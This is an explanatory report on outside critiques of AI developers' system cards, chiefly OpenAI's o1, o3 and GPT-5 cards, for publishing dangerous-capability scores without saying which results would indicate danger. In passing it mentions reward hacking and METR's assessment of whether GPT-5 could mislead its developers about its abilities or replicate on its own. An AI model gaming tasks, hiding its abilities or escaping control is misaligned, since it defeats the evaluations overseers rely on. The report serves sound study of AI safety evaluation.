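# Outside critiques of frontier AI system cards for not stating what result would indicate danger

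## What system cards claim and what a rule-out criterion is

A system card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a new model, describing the safety tests it ran and the conclusions it drew. Some developers call it a model card or model report. The contents vary a good deal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 covers misuse, "reward hacking" (a model gaming a task's scoring instead of doing the task), misalignment, and the welfare of the models. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini (2025) has sections on refusals, invented facts, and the identification of people in photographs.

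The leading developers also use their cards to report *dangerous capability evaluations*, which test whether a model could give substantial help towards severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. In one example from the o3 card, Pattern Labs, a security company to which OpenAI gave early access, set o3 a series of hacking challenges. The model solved 16 of the 19 easy ones, 7 of the 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones, and Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would be of only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. That conclusion sounds sensible, but OpenAI's summary doesn't give a score that would have changed it.

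From 2024 on, outside analysts repeatedly found that developers published scores and a verdict but rarely stated which scores would have led them to the opposite verdict.

### How a score becomes a release decision

The verdict matters because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each promised, in a written safety policy, to put stronger safeguards in place when a model reaches specified levels of ability.

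The first version of OpenAI's policy, the Preparedness Framework, was marked Beta and was in force when OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and its research agent Deep Research in February 2025. Under it, OpenAI graded models Low, Medium, High or Critical, and committed to deploying only those graded Medium or lower with safeguards in place. The biology grades depended on whom the model could help. Luca Righetti's *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (2024) quotes the definitions (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A Medium model helps existing experts create a known threat, while a High model helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field do so. OpenAI graded o1-preview Medium.

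On 15 April 2025 OpenAI replaced the Beta with version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It dropped the Low and Medium grades, which had not affected how it ran the policy, and kept High and Critical. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them even during development. The o3 card was the first under version 2, and the GPT-5 card later used it too.

Under version 2, a model goes from test scores to release in roughly these steps. OpenAI runs automated tests on a variant of the model that hardly ever refuses a request. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company set beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High or Critical capability. Staff compile the results into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders. If the scores stayed under the thresholds, the group may conclude that the model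 lacks the capability and recommend no further action. It can also recommend safeguards or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study. OpenAI's leadership then makes the final decision, overseen by a board committee. The scores inform the verdict but don't settle it, because OpenAI reserves room for "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

To keep a model at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), its baseline set of safeguards, Anthropic must show that the model is unlikely to reach any of the thresholds in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). If the company cannot show this, it treats the model as having reached one. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide. ASL-3 adds protection against determined misuse and against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers, and ASL-4 security would have to protect against theft by states.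 Version 2.2 of the policy, effective 14 May 2025, was in force for the Claude 4 card. That month Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2 and Opus 4 under ASL-3. Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose card also drew criticism, came out in February 2025 under version 2.0.

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro under version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 4 February 2025, which sets thresholds called "critical capability levels". The company runs "early warning evaluations", each with an *alert threshold* set low enough to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan, which may or may not include a pause.

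Two of these policies have since changed a lot. Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind released version 3.0 of its own in September 2025 and added a new kind of threshold, the "tracked capability level", in April 2026. Most of the criticism collected here concerns cards written under the earlier versions.

### A threshold in words and a result on a test

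A *capability threshold* is the level of ability, described in words, at which a company's policy demands stronger safeguards. The 2025 biology thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind look similar. OpenAI's High threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat, where "counterfactual" means beyond what the tools of 2021 could do. Anthropic's ASL-3 threshold is the ability to "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain such a weapon and use it. Google DeepMind's threshold is significant assistance to an actor with few resources, leading to a "substantial increase" in the ability to cause a mass casualty event.

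Meaningful, significant, substantial. A test yields a number, say 62%, and somebody has to decide whether 62% amounts to "meaningful".

A *rule-out criterion* is a stated test result that would justify concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives a hypothetical example. Before testing, a developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting will count as strong evidence against expert-level skill, because science undergraduates score 60%. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has the skill, and more tests would be needed. With a criterion like this, readers can check whether the result supports the developer's conclusion, which they cannot do with only the phrase "meaningful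 assistance".

A company can publish the threshold and omit the criterion. OpenAI has indicative thresholds, which are numbers of the right kind, but it published none of them in its framework. It promised to publish the scope of its testing, the evaluations for each category and its reasoning for the deployment decision, but not the indicative thresholds. Within weeks of version 2, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that the document "does not discuss details of the capability evals". Google DeepMind likewise described alert thresholds without giving any values.

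Anthropic came closer to stating a criterion in one area. Its policy has two thresholds for AI that automates AI research, and the company stated that it could rule out both by showing that a model cannot yet do a wide range of two-to-eight-hour software engineering tasks on its own. It specified the kind of test but not a pass rate. For biological weapons, the policy requires "strong evidence" of inability, and the people writing the report decide what counts as strong.

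A 2025 dispute shows how easily capability thresholds are confused with the tests for approaching them. In *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Obsolete accused the company of dropping a 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before training ASL-3 models. Anthropic replied that its current policy does define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Obsolete acknowledged this but correctly pointed out that the original promise also covered "warning sign evaluations", the tests that would show a model was getting close to a threshold, and that this part had been dropped.

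Wording thresholds this way is the norm in the industry. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that tests AI models for catastrophic risks, covers twelve companies and identifies only xAI and Magic as relying heavily on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft argues in its own policy that qualitative thresholds give useful flexibility while the science is still developing. The practice has continued since the 2025 policies. In its public summary for the recent Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic describes its higher risk thresholds in words and reasons that the model is weaker on most tests than Claude Opus 5.5, which does not reach those thresholds. Such wording is reasonable for a policy that has to last through several generations of tests, but it means companies must give the number in the system card, and critics complain that they usually didn't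 give one there.

### The other terms, in one invented case

A fictional example helps explain the remaining terms. A company, Northlake, wants to know whether its model could coach a novice through growing a dangerous virus. It writes a 100-question quiz about failed virology experiments and announces that a score under 30 will rule out the danger.

Twelve virologists take the quiz and average 55. This is the *expert baseline*, the score of human specialists on the same test. Without it, nobody outside Northlake could tell whether a score of 50 is weak or alarming.

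A *rule-in criterion* is a stated result that would justify concluding that the model has the dangerous capability. Northlake will treat the model as dangerous if six out of ten novices complete a harmless stand-in for the real procedure with the model's help. It doesn't use the quiz for this, because doing well on a quiz is very different from working in a laboratory. Many results would meet neither this criterion nor the rule-out criterion, such as a score of 70 on the quiz with no laboratory trial yet.

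*Uplift* is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. Novices with a search engine complete three steps of the laboratory procedure on average, and novices who also have the model complete five, so the uplift is two steps.

*Elicitation* covers the prompts, tools and number of attempts that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Northlake's model scores 27 and appears harmless when it gets one attempt per question and no search tool. It scores 58, higher than the virologists, with ten attempts and a search tool.

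Northlake's next three models then score 94, 96 and 95. These scores are all so near the top that the quiz no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones, which is called *saturation*.

The laboratory trial is a *load-bearing evaluation*, a test on which the verdict depends. Northlake also reports the results of a chemistry exam, but only as information, because no score on that exam would have altered its decision.

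The last term, *falsification condition*, means evidence that would have changed the report's overall conclusion if the company had found it. A rule-in or rule-out criterion applies only to a single test. For example, Northlake might write that it would have declared the model dangerous if the model had beaten the virologists on the quiz and also given novices an uplift of four steps or more. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers for both kinds of statement because a company usually weighs several tests together, and no single test has to be decisive.

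### Complaints that often travel with this one

Critics have many other complaints about system cards, including late publication. That complaint is fair, but it is separate from whether a card states its criteria, which a developer can do or fail to do whenever it publishes.

Another complaint is that the tests were too easy. The two complaints can conflict, because a model's failure on an easy test is good evidence that it cannot do the harder real-world task. Righetti bases his reading of the o1-preview card entirely on this logic, requiring that the test be clearly easier than helping a novice and that the model clearly fail it. An easy test does harm when a model passes it and the developer still concludes that the model is safe.

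Righetti did not make the much bigger claim that the verdict was wrong. He wrote that he couldn't tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of High risk, and didn't know whether OpenAI could. Zach Stein-Perlman's 2025 post for AI Lab Watch, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, gives an example of a correct verdict based on inadequate tests. Meta had concluded from weak hacking scores that one of its models lacked dangerous cyber capabilities. Other researchers reran the tests with better elicitation and got far higher scores. The model still wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests had not established that.

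AI Lab Watch both asks for criteria and judges that o3's biology scores "seem to suggest" a dangerous capability. That judgment is about the model, so it needs evidence about what the scores mean in a real laboratory, while the complaint about missing criteria can be checked by reading the card alone.

Another critique concerns which model the developer tested. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major releases, argued in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI had largely run the tests on something other than the o1 it released. If he was right, even perfect criteria would not have fixed the card. The table below includes his critique as related to the main complaint, along with two others that concern a policy more than a card.

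| Date | Author or source | Card or policy criticised | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Righetti | OpenAI o1-preview | The multiple-choice tests do not show that the model cannot help a novice in the laboratory |
| December 2024 | Mowshowitz | OpenAI o1 | OpenAI largely did not test the model it released |
| April 2025 | *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | Thresholds in words, no details of the tests |
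| May 2025 | Obsolete | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | The promised "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 are missing |
| Mid-2025 | AI Lab Watch | OpenAI Deep Research | 70% on professional-level hacking challenges, with no score named that would indicate danger |
| Mid-2025 | AI Lab Watch | OpenAI o3 | Biology scores at or above expert level on most tests, with no account of what would change the verdict |
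| Mid-2025 | AI Lab Watch | Google DeepMind Gemini 2.5 Pro | Six multiple-choice biology and weapons tests with no human comparison and no stated danger line |
| Mid-2025 | AI Lab Watch | Anthropic Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Thresholds printed for many tests, mostly without their meaning or which tests were load-bearing |
| August 2025 | McCaslin and colleagues | Model reports in general | Many lack enough information on how results informed the judgement of danger |

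## How a low score can rule out a danger, tested on OpenAI's o1-preview

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it had not yet measured whether the model could coach a novice through laboratory work. It relied on three sets of multiple-choice biology questions as proxies. Later that year, Luca Righetti argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence that a proxy like this can show that a model is unable to help only if the test is clearly easier than helping a novice and the model clearly fails it.

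Failing to swim a length of the local pool rules out being able to swim the English Channel. Someone who passes that test probably can't swim the Channel either, but the test alone doesn't rule it out.

### Why failing counts for more than passing

Some invented numbers show how lopsided this is. Suppose a company thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model is dangerous, in the sense that it could coach a novice to make a weapon. The company gives the model a fairly easy quiz. A dangerous model would pass 95% of the time, because anything able to coach a novice should know the basics. A safe model would pass 40% of the time, because plenty of models know the basics and still make poor coaches. Out of 1,000 models in this position, 300 are dangerous and 700 are safe, and the results look like this:

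| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 285 | 15 |
| Safe models | 280 | 420 |
| Share that are dangerous | 285 of 565, about 50% | 15 of 435, about 3% |

So a fail cuts the probability of danger from 30% to about 3%, while a pass raises it only to about 50%. In terms of odds, failing divides them by 12 and passing multiplies them by roughly 2.4. (Whether 3% is low enough is a further decision, which the company would have to make and defend.)

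The 95% depends on the test being clearly easier than the real task. If the quiz is so hard that a dangerous model passes only 60% of the time, a fail lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 30% to 22%. The failure also has to be clear. Real tests produce scores, and a dangerous model could easily score a point or two below the experts, so a near miss gives the company very little evidence that the model is safe.

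In an earlier Planned Obsolescence post, from August 2024, Righetti called this a "weird one-directionality". He imagined a chief executive who relaxes and releases a model after learning that AI models do much worse than PhD-level researchers at fixing faulty laboratory protocols, as the AI-for-science company FutureHouse had recently found. Righetti then asked what the executive should conclude if next year's model passed, and answered "maybe". In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, which scored about as well as experts on FutureHouse's test.

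To show that a model *is* dangerous, Righetti wanted a far more expensive test. In his hypothetical trial, non-experts would each get $50,000, a garage-style laboratory and perhaps three months to make a relatively harmless virus, half of them with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. The trial would still need a threshold for danger, and Righetti left open whether a 5% success rate would justify drastic action, or 50%. He also pointed out that OpenAI had faced the same problem in an earlier biology study. Its researchers treated an expert's mark of 8 out of 10 on written tasks as a sign of increased concern, and admitted that the figure was fairly arbitrary.

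### OpenAI's claim about laboratory skills

To justify a Medium grade instead of a High, OpenAI (2024) dismissed in one sentence the possibility that its models could help non-experts, saying that making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace."

That sentence mattered because a Medium grade did not commit OpenAI to any special precautions, while a High grade would have blocked the release until safeguards brought the risk back down. Righetti's examples of such safeguards were removing weapons-related material from the training data and training the model to refuse more reliably.

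OpenAI already used indicator thresholds under the Beta framework, but it published none for the biology tests, so readers can't tell whether o1-preview scored far below the thresholds, close to them or above them.

It is also unclear what OpenAI meant. It may have meant that no chatbot can ever replace practice at the bench, in which case no quiz score could have changed the verdict. Or it may have meant that this model's advice wasn't good enough yet. Later events favour the second reading. According to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), OpenAI executives expected their forthcoming models to reach High, which is hard to reconcile with the view that no chatbot can replace bench practice.

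Righetti's August post gave the example of a novice who has never used a pipette and would need months of practice. But OpenAI's definition of High covered people with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, and some of them will have used a pipette. One reader of the post reported learning to use one as a high-school intern, and said that people with radical beliefs and science degrees are not hard to find. If this reader is right, manual skill is a smaller obstacle than OpenAI implied, and good troubleshooting advice matters more.

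OpenAI was working with Los Alamos National Laboratory on a direct test, a full laboratory evaluation, but it released o1-preview before finishing that work and shared no preliminary results. In the meantime, it used the multiple-choice questions as an "early indicator".

### The three tests

The table shows the scores from OpenAI's charts and the expert scores that Righetti took from FutureHouse. The model answered each question 32 times, and OpenAI graded its most common answer.

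| Test | Questions | GPT-4o | o1-preview without safety training | o1-preview, near-final | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | 108 | 57.4% | 74.5% | 73.1% | about 79% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | not stated | 66.7% | 69.1% | 66.7% | not given |
| Cloning Scenarios | 33 | 39.4% | 39.4% | 36.4% | about 60% |

Righetti quoted 74.5%, 69.1% and 39.4% as the scores of a near-final o1-preview, but in OpenAI's charts those scores belong to a research version without safety training. The near-final model did slightly worse on all three. This small mistake hardly affects his argument, and the research version is arguably the better one to use, since the question is what the model can do when it doesn't refuse.

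ProtocolQA, FutureHouse's troubleshooting test, takes standard molecular biology protocols with errors added or details removed and asks the model to pick the right fix. Righetti thought the test was harder than many textbook exams but at the easy end of real laboratory work, particularly because the answers are multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence that o1-preview couldn't help.

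The final version of o1-preview did not fail the test, scoring 81% against about 79% for experts who could search the web. The difference is about two questions out of 108, so it is best treated as a tie. OpenAI reported the 81% in its text but left out the expert score, which FutureHouse had already published. If the invented example above is any guide, this result should have made OpenAI more worried.

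The tacit knowledge test covers things people in a field know but rarely write down. OpenAI created it with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with experience of dangerous pathogens. Neither released sample questions, so outsiders can't judge whether the test is clearly easier than helping a novice. Righetti guessed that it was harder than ProtocolQA, but that a clear failure could still be decent evidence.

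OpenAI gave no expert score, so readers can't tell whether o1-preview failed. OpenAI wrote that the model had "non-trivially" outperformed GPT-4o, but the gap was 2.4 points for the research version and zero for the near-final one. Even the 2.4-point gap looks doubtful, because OpenAI had reported 69% for GPT-4o in the *GPT-4o* system card on what appears to be the same test, using the consensus of 10 answers instead of 32.

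A score of 69% might also be better than it sounds. Righetti pointed out that in MMLU, a widely used general knowledge benchmark, only 43% of the virology questions were free of errors. If Gryphon's questions had similar flaws, even a perfect virologist would score well below 100%. And a model that did very well on one pathogen and badly on another would get a middling average and still be dangerous.

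Cloning Scenarios is the only one of the three tests on which o1-preview was clearly behind experts. Each question requires tracking pieces of DNA through a multi-step experiment to work out the final product. Experts typically need 10 to 60 minutes and specialised software per question, and they get 60% right. Guessing would score 20%, and o1-preview scored about halfway between that and the expert score.

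A score of 39.4% on 33 questions is 13 correct answers. With so few questions, chance variation alone gives a plausible range of about 23% to 56%, which is still below the experts' score. Righetti wondered whether something was wrong with the measurement, because four of the five models in the chart had scored exactly 39.4%. He believed there were 41 questions. With 33, each question is worth about three percentage points, which makes ties less surprising, though a four-way tie is still a bit odd.

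The bigger problem is that this test isn't clearly easier than helping a novice. FutureHouse built it to see whether models could assist professional biologists with new research. Righetti noted that some weapons involve no cloning, and that the cloning work for some viruses may be simpler than what these questions cover. A model could therefore fail the test and still be useful to a novice. The test resembles the hard quiz in the example, where a fail lowers the probability of danger only to 22%.

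A model that fails alone may also do better with a person's help. Righetti gave the example of OpenAI's long-form biology questions. GPT-4o apparently scored close to zero on them alone, but novices scored 50–70% with its help, compared with 20–30% using only the internet. He admitted that OpenAI might have changed the questions or the marking between the two tests, so the results may not be comparable. The experts who took the cloning test also had DNA software that o1-preview lacked, although the US AI Safety Institute later gave the model such tools and saw no clear effect on its cloning score.

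None of the three tests meets both of Righetti's conditions. The other biology results in OpenAI's card don't support the claim about laboratory skills either. In one exercise, biology experts compared answers from the research version of o1-preview with answers written by human experts. They judged the model's procedure easier to carry out in a laboratory in 74% of comparisons, which, if anything, suggests danger.

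In another exercise, OpenAI set up models as agents and gave them tasks that a laboratory assistant might do, such as ordering DNA online. With a browser tool, o1-preview succeeded in 10% of its attempts at the DNA order. OpenAI concluded that its models could not yet automate this kind of work. But the older GPT-4 Turbo succeeded in 100% of its attempts at the same task with the same tool. The set-up is therefore a likely cause of o1-preview's low score, so the score is not clear evidence that the model is incapable of the task.

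Righetti wrote that his analysis was possible only because OpenAI's Preparedness team had published so much, that he respected them for it, and that other companies disclosed far less about their methods. He also welcomed the planned laboratory study. He concluded only that the published evidence was not enough to determine the grade. He later co-wrote the STREAM standard.

### New baselines in the December card

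OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December 2024. In the accompanying card, OpenAI (2024) gave the model the same Medium grade and repeated the sentence about hands-on skills word for word. But the supporting evidence had changed quite a lot, and several of the changes filled gaps that Righetti had identified. It is unclear whether his post prompted them.

The most useful addition was an expert baseline for the tacit knowledge test. The experts' consensus answers scored 80% and the median expert scored 57%. Every model OpenAI tested scored between the two. Righetti had speculated that o1-preview might already match experts on this test, and it did outscore the median expert.

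A baseline alone isn't enough to show whether a score indicates danger. OpenAI reported that o1 scored below the consensus but above the median expert, and didn't say which comparison bore on its verdict.

OpenAI also made ProtocolQA harder by removing the multiple-choice options, so the model had to write its own answer. It then recruited 19 PhD scientists with at least a year of laboratory experience to take the new version. Their consensus answers scored 57%, the median scientist scored 42%, and all the models scored lower than both. This is the best evidence for a rule-out in either card, because the models, at least in the form OpenAI ran them, failed a test that is still easier than coaching a novice in person.

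The results on BioLP-Bench, another set of written troubleshooting questions, are less reassuring. Experts averaged 38.4%, while o1 scored 33–34% and o1-preview 36%. Righetti had already mentioned the o1-preview result in a footnote, saying OpenAI ought to have checked it. OpenAI wrote that the models "slightly underperform" the experts, but a slight shortfall rules out very little. The list of tests no longer included Cloning Scenarios, where o1-preview had trailed the experts most clearly.

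Low scores on troubleshooting questions could rule out danger only for a short time. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from UK AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, finds that current systems are up to 90% better than human experts at troubleshooting support for laboratory experiments.

### Which o1 did OpenAI test?

Zvi Mowshowitz had a more basic objection to the December card. It often showed o1 scoring worse than o1-preview, the model it replaced, which didn't match users' experience of the two models. For example, o1 solved 13% of the professional-level hacking challenges and o1-preview solved 16%.

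An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained that OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests, which its risk grades are based on, on an earlier version of o1 that was worse at following instructions. Mowshowitz was furious that OpenAI had, as he saw it, labelled the results "o1", released them alongside o1, and used them to certify a better model than the one it had tested. He sent OpenAI a draft and asked which results described the released model. After two days without a substantive answer, he published.

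He overstated some of his criticism. The original card did disclose, in a line that was easy to miss, that the Preparedness tests used a "near-final" o1 model. He also assumed that METR had probably worked with the final o1, but the card stated that METR had used an earlier version.

On 19 December, two weeks after the release, OpenAI (2024) clarified the scope of its testing in a new section of the online card. It had run the tests of refusals, jailbreaks and similar behaviour on the released model, so Mowshowitz was wrong to dismiss those results. But he was right about the tests that mattered for dangerous capabilities, because OpenAI had run the Preparedness tests and the external red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave, on the near-final version. OpenAI described the later changes as incremental improvements in following instructions and formats, and had determined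 that the earlier results still applied.

That may be true, but OpenAI gave no scores to support it, and its own numbers are a reason for caution. Between the near-final and final versions of o1-preview, the ProtocolQA score had risen from 73% to 81%, and the share of professional hacking challenges solved had risen from 2.5% to 7.3%. Late changes can evidently move these scores a good deal. OpenAI had also blamed o1's weak hacking results largely on its poorer instruction-following, which OpenAI said was one of the things it improved before release. It therefore ruled out a Medium cyber grade by testing a model with a known weakness, and did not change the grade after reducing that weakness.

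Government testers at US AISI and UK AISI had a similar experience but drew more cautious conclusions. In their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, they reported that their version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. After they adapted their set-up to compensate, o1 performed largely on a par with earlier models. They added that a version better optimised for tool use might do better on many of the tests, and they made no claims about other versions of o1.

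OpenAI acknowledged the general problem in the December card, writing that its Preparedness results were a "lower bound for potential risks", because better prompting or further training could bring out more ability. Mowshowitz agreed with that description but objected to how OpenAI used it. He argued that to call a model safe, a company needs an *upper* bound on what the model can do. A low score can establish one if the model fails an easy test by a margin wider than any improvement that better prompting or last-minute training might bring. OpenAI never stated how wide it thought that margin should be. Mowshowitz didn't think this omission had hidden a disaster. He would have been surprised to learn that o1 deserved a High in any category, though not that it deserved a Medium in more of them.

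## High scores without a stated danger line in OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 cards

Failing an easy test is decent evidence that a model is safe, but OpenAI couldn't rely on that for some of its biology tests in April 2025, because its new models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, beat specialists on them. OpenAI still concluded that neither model reached the High threshold in biology, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. It may well have been right, since answering questions about laboratory work is much easier than guiding a novice through it. But OpenAI didn't say what score would be too high, which anyone making this argument needs to do.

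### Four biology tests

The table shows the four biology tests in OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*. OpenAI ran several versions of each model, with and without web browsing, including "helpful-only" versions trained to answer even unsafe requests. The consensus figures are the experts' scores as a group.

| Test | Human baseline | o3 and o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on the stages of making a biological threat | none given | Helpful-only versions above 20% at all five stages |
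| Virology troubleshooting, 350 questions | 40% average | All versions above 40% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers, 108 questions | 42% median, 54% consensus | All versions below 54%, one above 42% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63% for an 80th-percentile expert, 80% consensus | All versions above 63%, none above 80% |

Readers can learn very little from the long-form and virology results. OpenAI said the long-form test was reaching saturation, but gave no human score for comparison. On the virology test, even GPT-4o, a model from 2024, beat the human average. Either GPT-4o was already alarming or beating humans on this test is little evidence of danger, and OpenAI did not say which it believed.

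ProtocolQA gives OpenAI its best support, because almost every version scored below the median of 19 PhD scientists. The exception was the helpful-only o3 with browsing. Awkwardly, that is close to the version that matters most, because OpenAI's own framework calls for testing the strongest settings on a model that hardly ever refuses. (OpenAI did warn that browsing can inflate scores, since a model may simply look up the answer.)

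Whether the tacit knowledge result indicated danger depends on which baseline OpenAI used as its danger line. Every version of o3 scored above the 80th-percentile expert, but none scored above the expert consensus.

OpenAI concluded that several of its tests showed models "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would count as High. It expected models to cross that threshold soon. It had used the same wording in February for its research agent, Deep Research.

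To be on the cusp is to be close to a line, so OpenAI presumably had some idea where the line was. Zach Stein-Perlman objected on AI Lab Watch that the company never explained how it got from the scores to this conclusion, or how it thought test scores translated into help for a real novice. He overstated the scores a little when he wrote that o3 matched or substantially beat the expert baseline on every test after the first. On ProtocolQA, only the one browsing version did so, and only against the median. His complaint still holds, because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the shortfall on ProtocolQA kept o3 below High or whether o3 would have stayed below High anyway.

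Describing a model as "on the cusp" does not determine whether OpenAI treats it as High. In August OpenAI wrote that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp", and this time it treated the model as High, as a precaution.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote mainly about gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. He tentatively supported its release, and he thought OpenAI's biology tests were reasonable and the outside experts who reviewed them were well chosen. But he wasn't convinced that the tests ruled out High. He guessed there was a 25% chance that gpt-oss-120b would, in retrospect, turn out to meet the definition of High, and a 35% chance that o3 would.

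### What counts as "sufficient" hacking

OpenAI gave two reasons for keeping o3 and o4-mini below High in cybersecurity. One was that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), hacking exercises in which the solver must find a hidden string in a deliberately vulnerable system. OpenAI used more than 100 public challenges and gave the models 12 attempts at each. It reported scores of 59% for o3 and 41% for o4-mini on the professional set.

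OpenAI did not state whether o3's 59% on the professional challenges was below the level that would indicate danger. AI Lab Watch pointed out that Deep Research had scored 70% on them without using the internet. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), that agent ran on an early version of o3. OpenAI did not rate it High in cybersecurity either.

If the danger line was 50%, both o3 and Deep Research had crossed it and OpenAI's verdict was wrong. If it was 65%, only Deep Research had crossed it. If it was 80%, neither had. Or perhaps no score on these challenges would have been enough for High, in which case the result shouldn't have been one of the two reasons for the verdict. A reader can't tell which of these is true, and so can't check the claim. Together, the two results show at most that any fixed line must have been above 70%, assuming OpenAI scored both models the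 same way.

OpenAI wrote that it compares the CTF results with "the thresholds established by the Preparedness Framework". But those thresholds are described in words. A model is High if it automates whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automates the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities". Neither description includes a percentage of CTFs that a model would have to solve.

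OpenAI's other reason was much better. It had built two "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model must break into from start to finish. One imitated a small online retailer, where the attacker starts on one machine and has to steal sensitive data from cloud storage. The other was a smaller exercise in gaining administrator privileges, which OpenAI deliberately made easier. OpenAI gave the models the goal alone, with a rough plan, or with part of the code for a solution. Both models could solve the scenarios with the code, but neither could solve either one without it, so OpenAI concluded that they did not pose a high risk of autonomous operations.

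This comes close to a rule-out criterion, because a model that can't complete an easy, artificial break-in without someone giving it part of the answer is unlikely to run serious attacks by itself. But OpenAI did not say what it would conclude if a model succeeded.

### GPT-5 and the cyber range

For the GPT-5 card in August 2025, OpenAI expanded the range from two scenarios to five and ran each one 30 times. The main model, gpt-5-thinking, solved none of them unaided. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini solved the privilege scenario twice when given only the goal. When it was also given a rough plan, it became the first model to solve the online retailer scenario. A model had now solved both of the original scenarios without the solution code, so OpenAI could not reuse the reason it had given in April.

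OpenAI reached the same conclusion for a different reason. It wrote that the results did not meet "the bar for establishing significant cyber risk", because the privilege scenario required little depth of skill and the model had needed considerable help with the others.

OpenAI's main measure for the range is the chance that at least one of 12 attempts works. By the usual formula, two successes in 30, which may sound negligible, come to about 65% on that measure.

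OpenAI could still be right that GPT-5 fell short of "the bar". It had admitted in April that the privilege scenario lacked realism, and outside testing also supported its view. Pattern Labs found that gpt-5-thinking solved 17 of 18 easy challenges, 8 of 14 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded, as it had for o3, that the model would be of only limited help to an attacker. But OpenAI did not say in April or August where the bar was, so readers can't tell whether GPT-5 fell short of the same bar as o3 or whether OpenAI had raised it. AI Lab Watch's complaint about o3 therefore also applies to GPT-5.

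### Self-improvement without a human comparison

OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved modestly on every AI self-improvement test but "did not meet our High thresholds". OpenAI didn't print those thresholds. Its framework defines a High model as one whose effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024.

OpenAI used six tests. In the hardest, the model had to diagnose 20 real problems from inside OpenAI, each of which had taken a team more than a day to solve. GPT-5 got the best score of any model, 2%. A good mid-career engineer might also fail at these problems, so a model could deserve a High rating and still score close to zero. One of the easier tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of well-specified software fixes. GPT-5 solved about 75% of them in its default setting, but OpenAI had already said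 in the o3 card that such tasks are much simpler than a research assistant's work.

The most relevant test is probably reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff. In April o3 scored 44%, and GPT-5 later scored higher. OpenAI had described o3's performance on its more realistic and open-ended tests as poor. That is a fair description of o3's 18% on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, but less obviously of its 44% on changes made by some of the best-paid engineers in the world. OpenAI gave no figure for how a mid-career engineer would do on the same tasks.

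### METR's 20 hours

METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks and asked a narrower set of questions. According to OpenAI's summary, METR found it unlikely that the model could speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, survive and spread on its own ("rogue replication"), or seriously mislead its developers about its abilities. METR thought these conclusions would still hold after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

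Its main measurement was the *time horizon*, the length of software task that a model completes half the time, judged by how long a human needs. GPT-5's was about 2 hours 15 minutes. By itself, that number has the same problem as OpenAI's 59%, because it doesn't show how long a time horizon would indicate danger.

METR gave a partial answer in its November 2025 follow-up report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes. METR projected the trend forward six months on pessimistic assumptions, got 13 hours 25 minutes, and judged that most other reasonable projections would stay under 20 hours. It said a model at that level would still fall short of what either tenfold acceleration or rogue replication requires.

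It explained that a researcher who has to check all AI-written code can't work ten times faster if checking takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write the code. So a tenfold speed-up would need almost full automation with very little supervision. A model that fails half of its 20-hour tasks is too unreliable for that, and METR had found that models usually do worse in messy real settings than on its tests.

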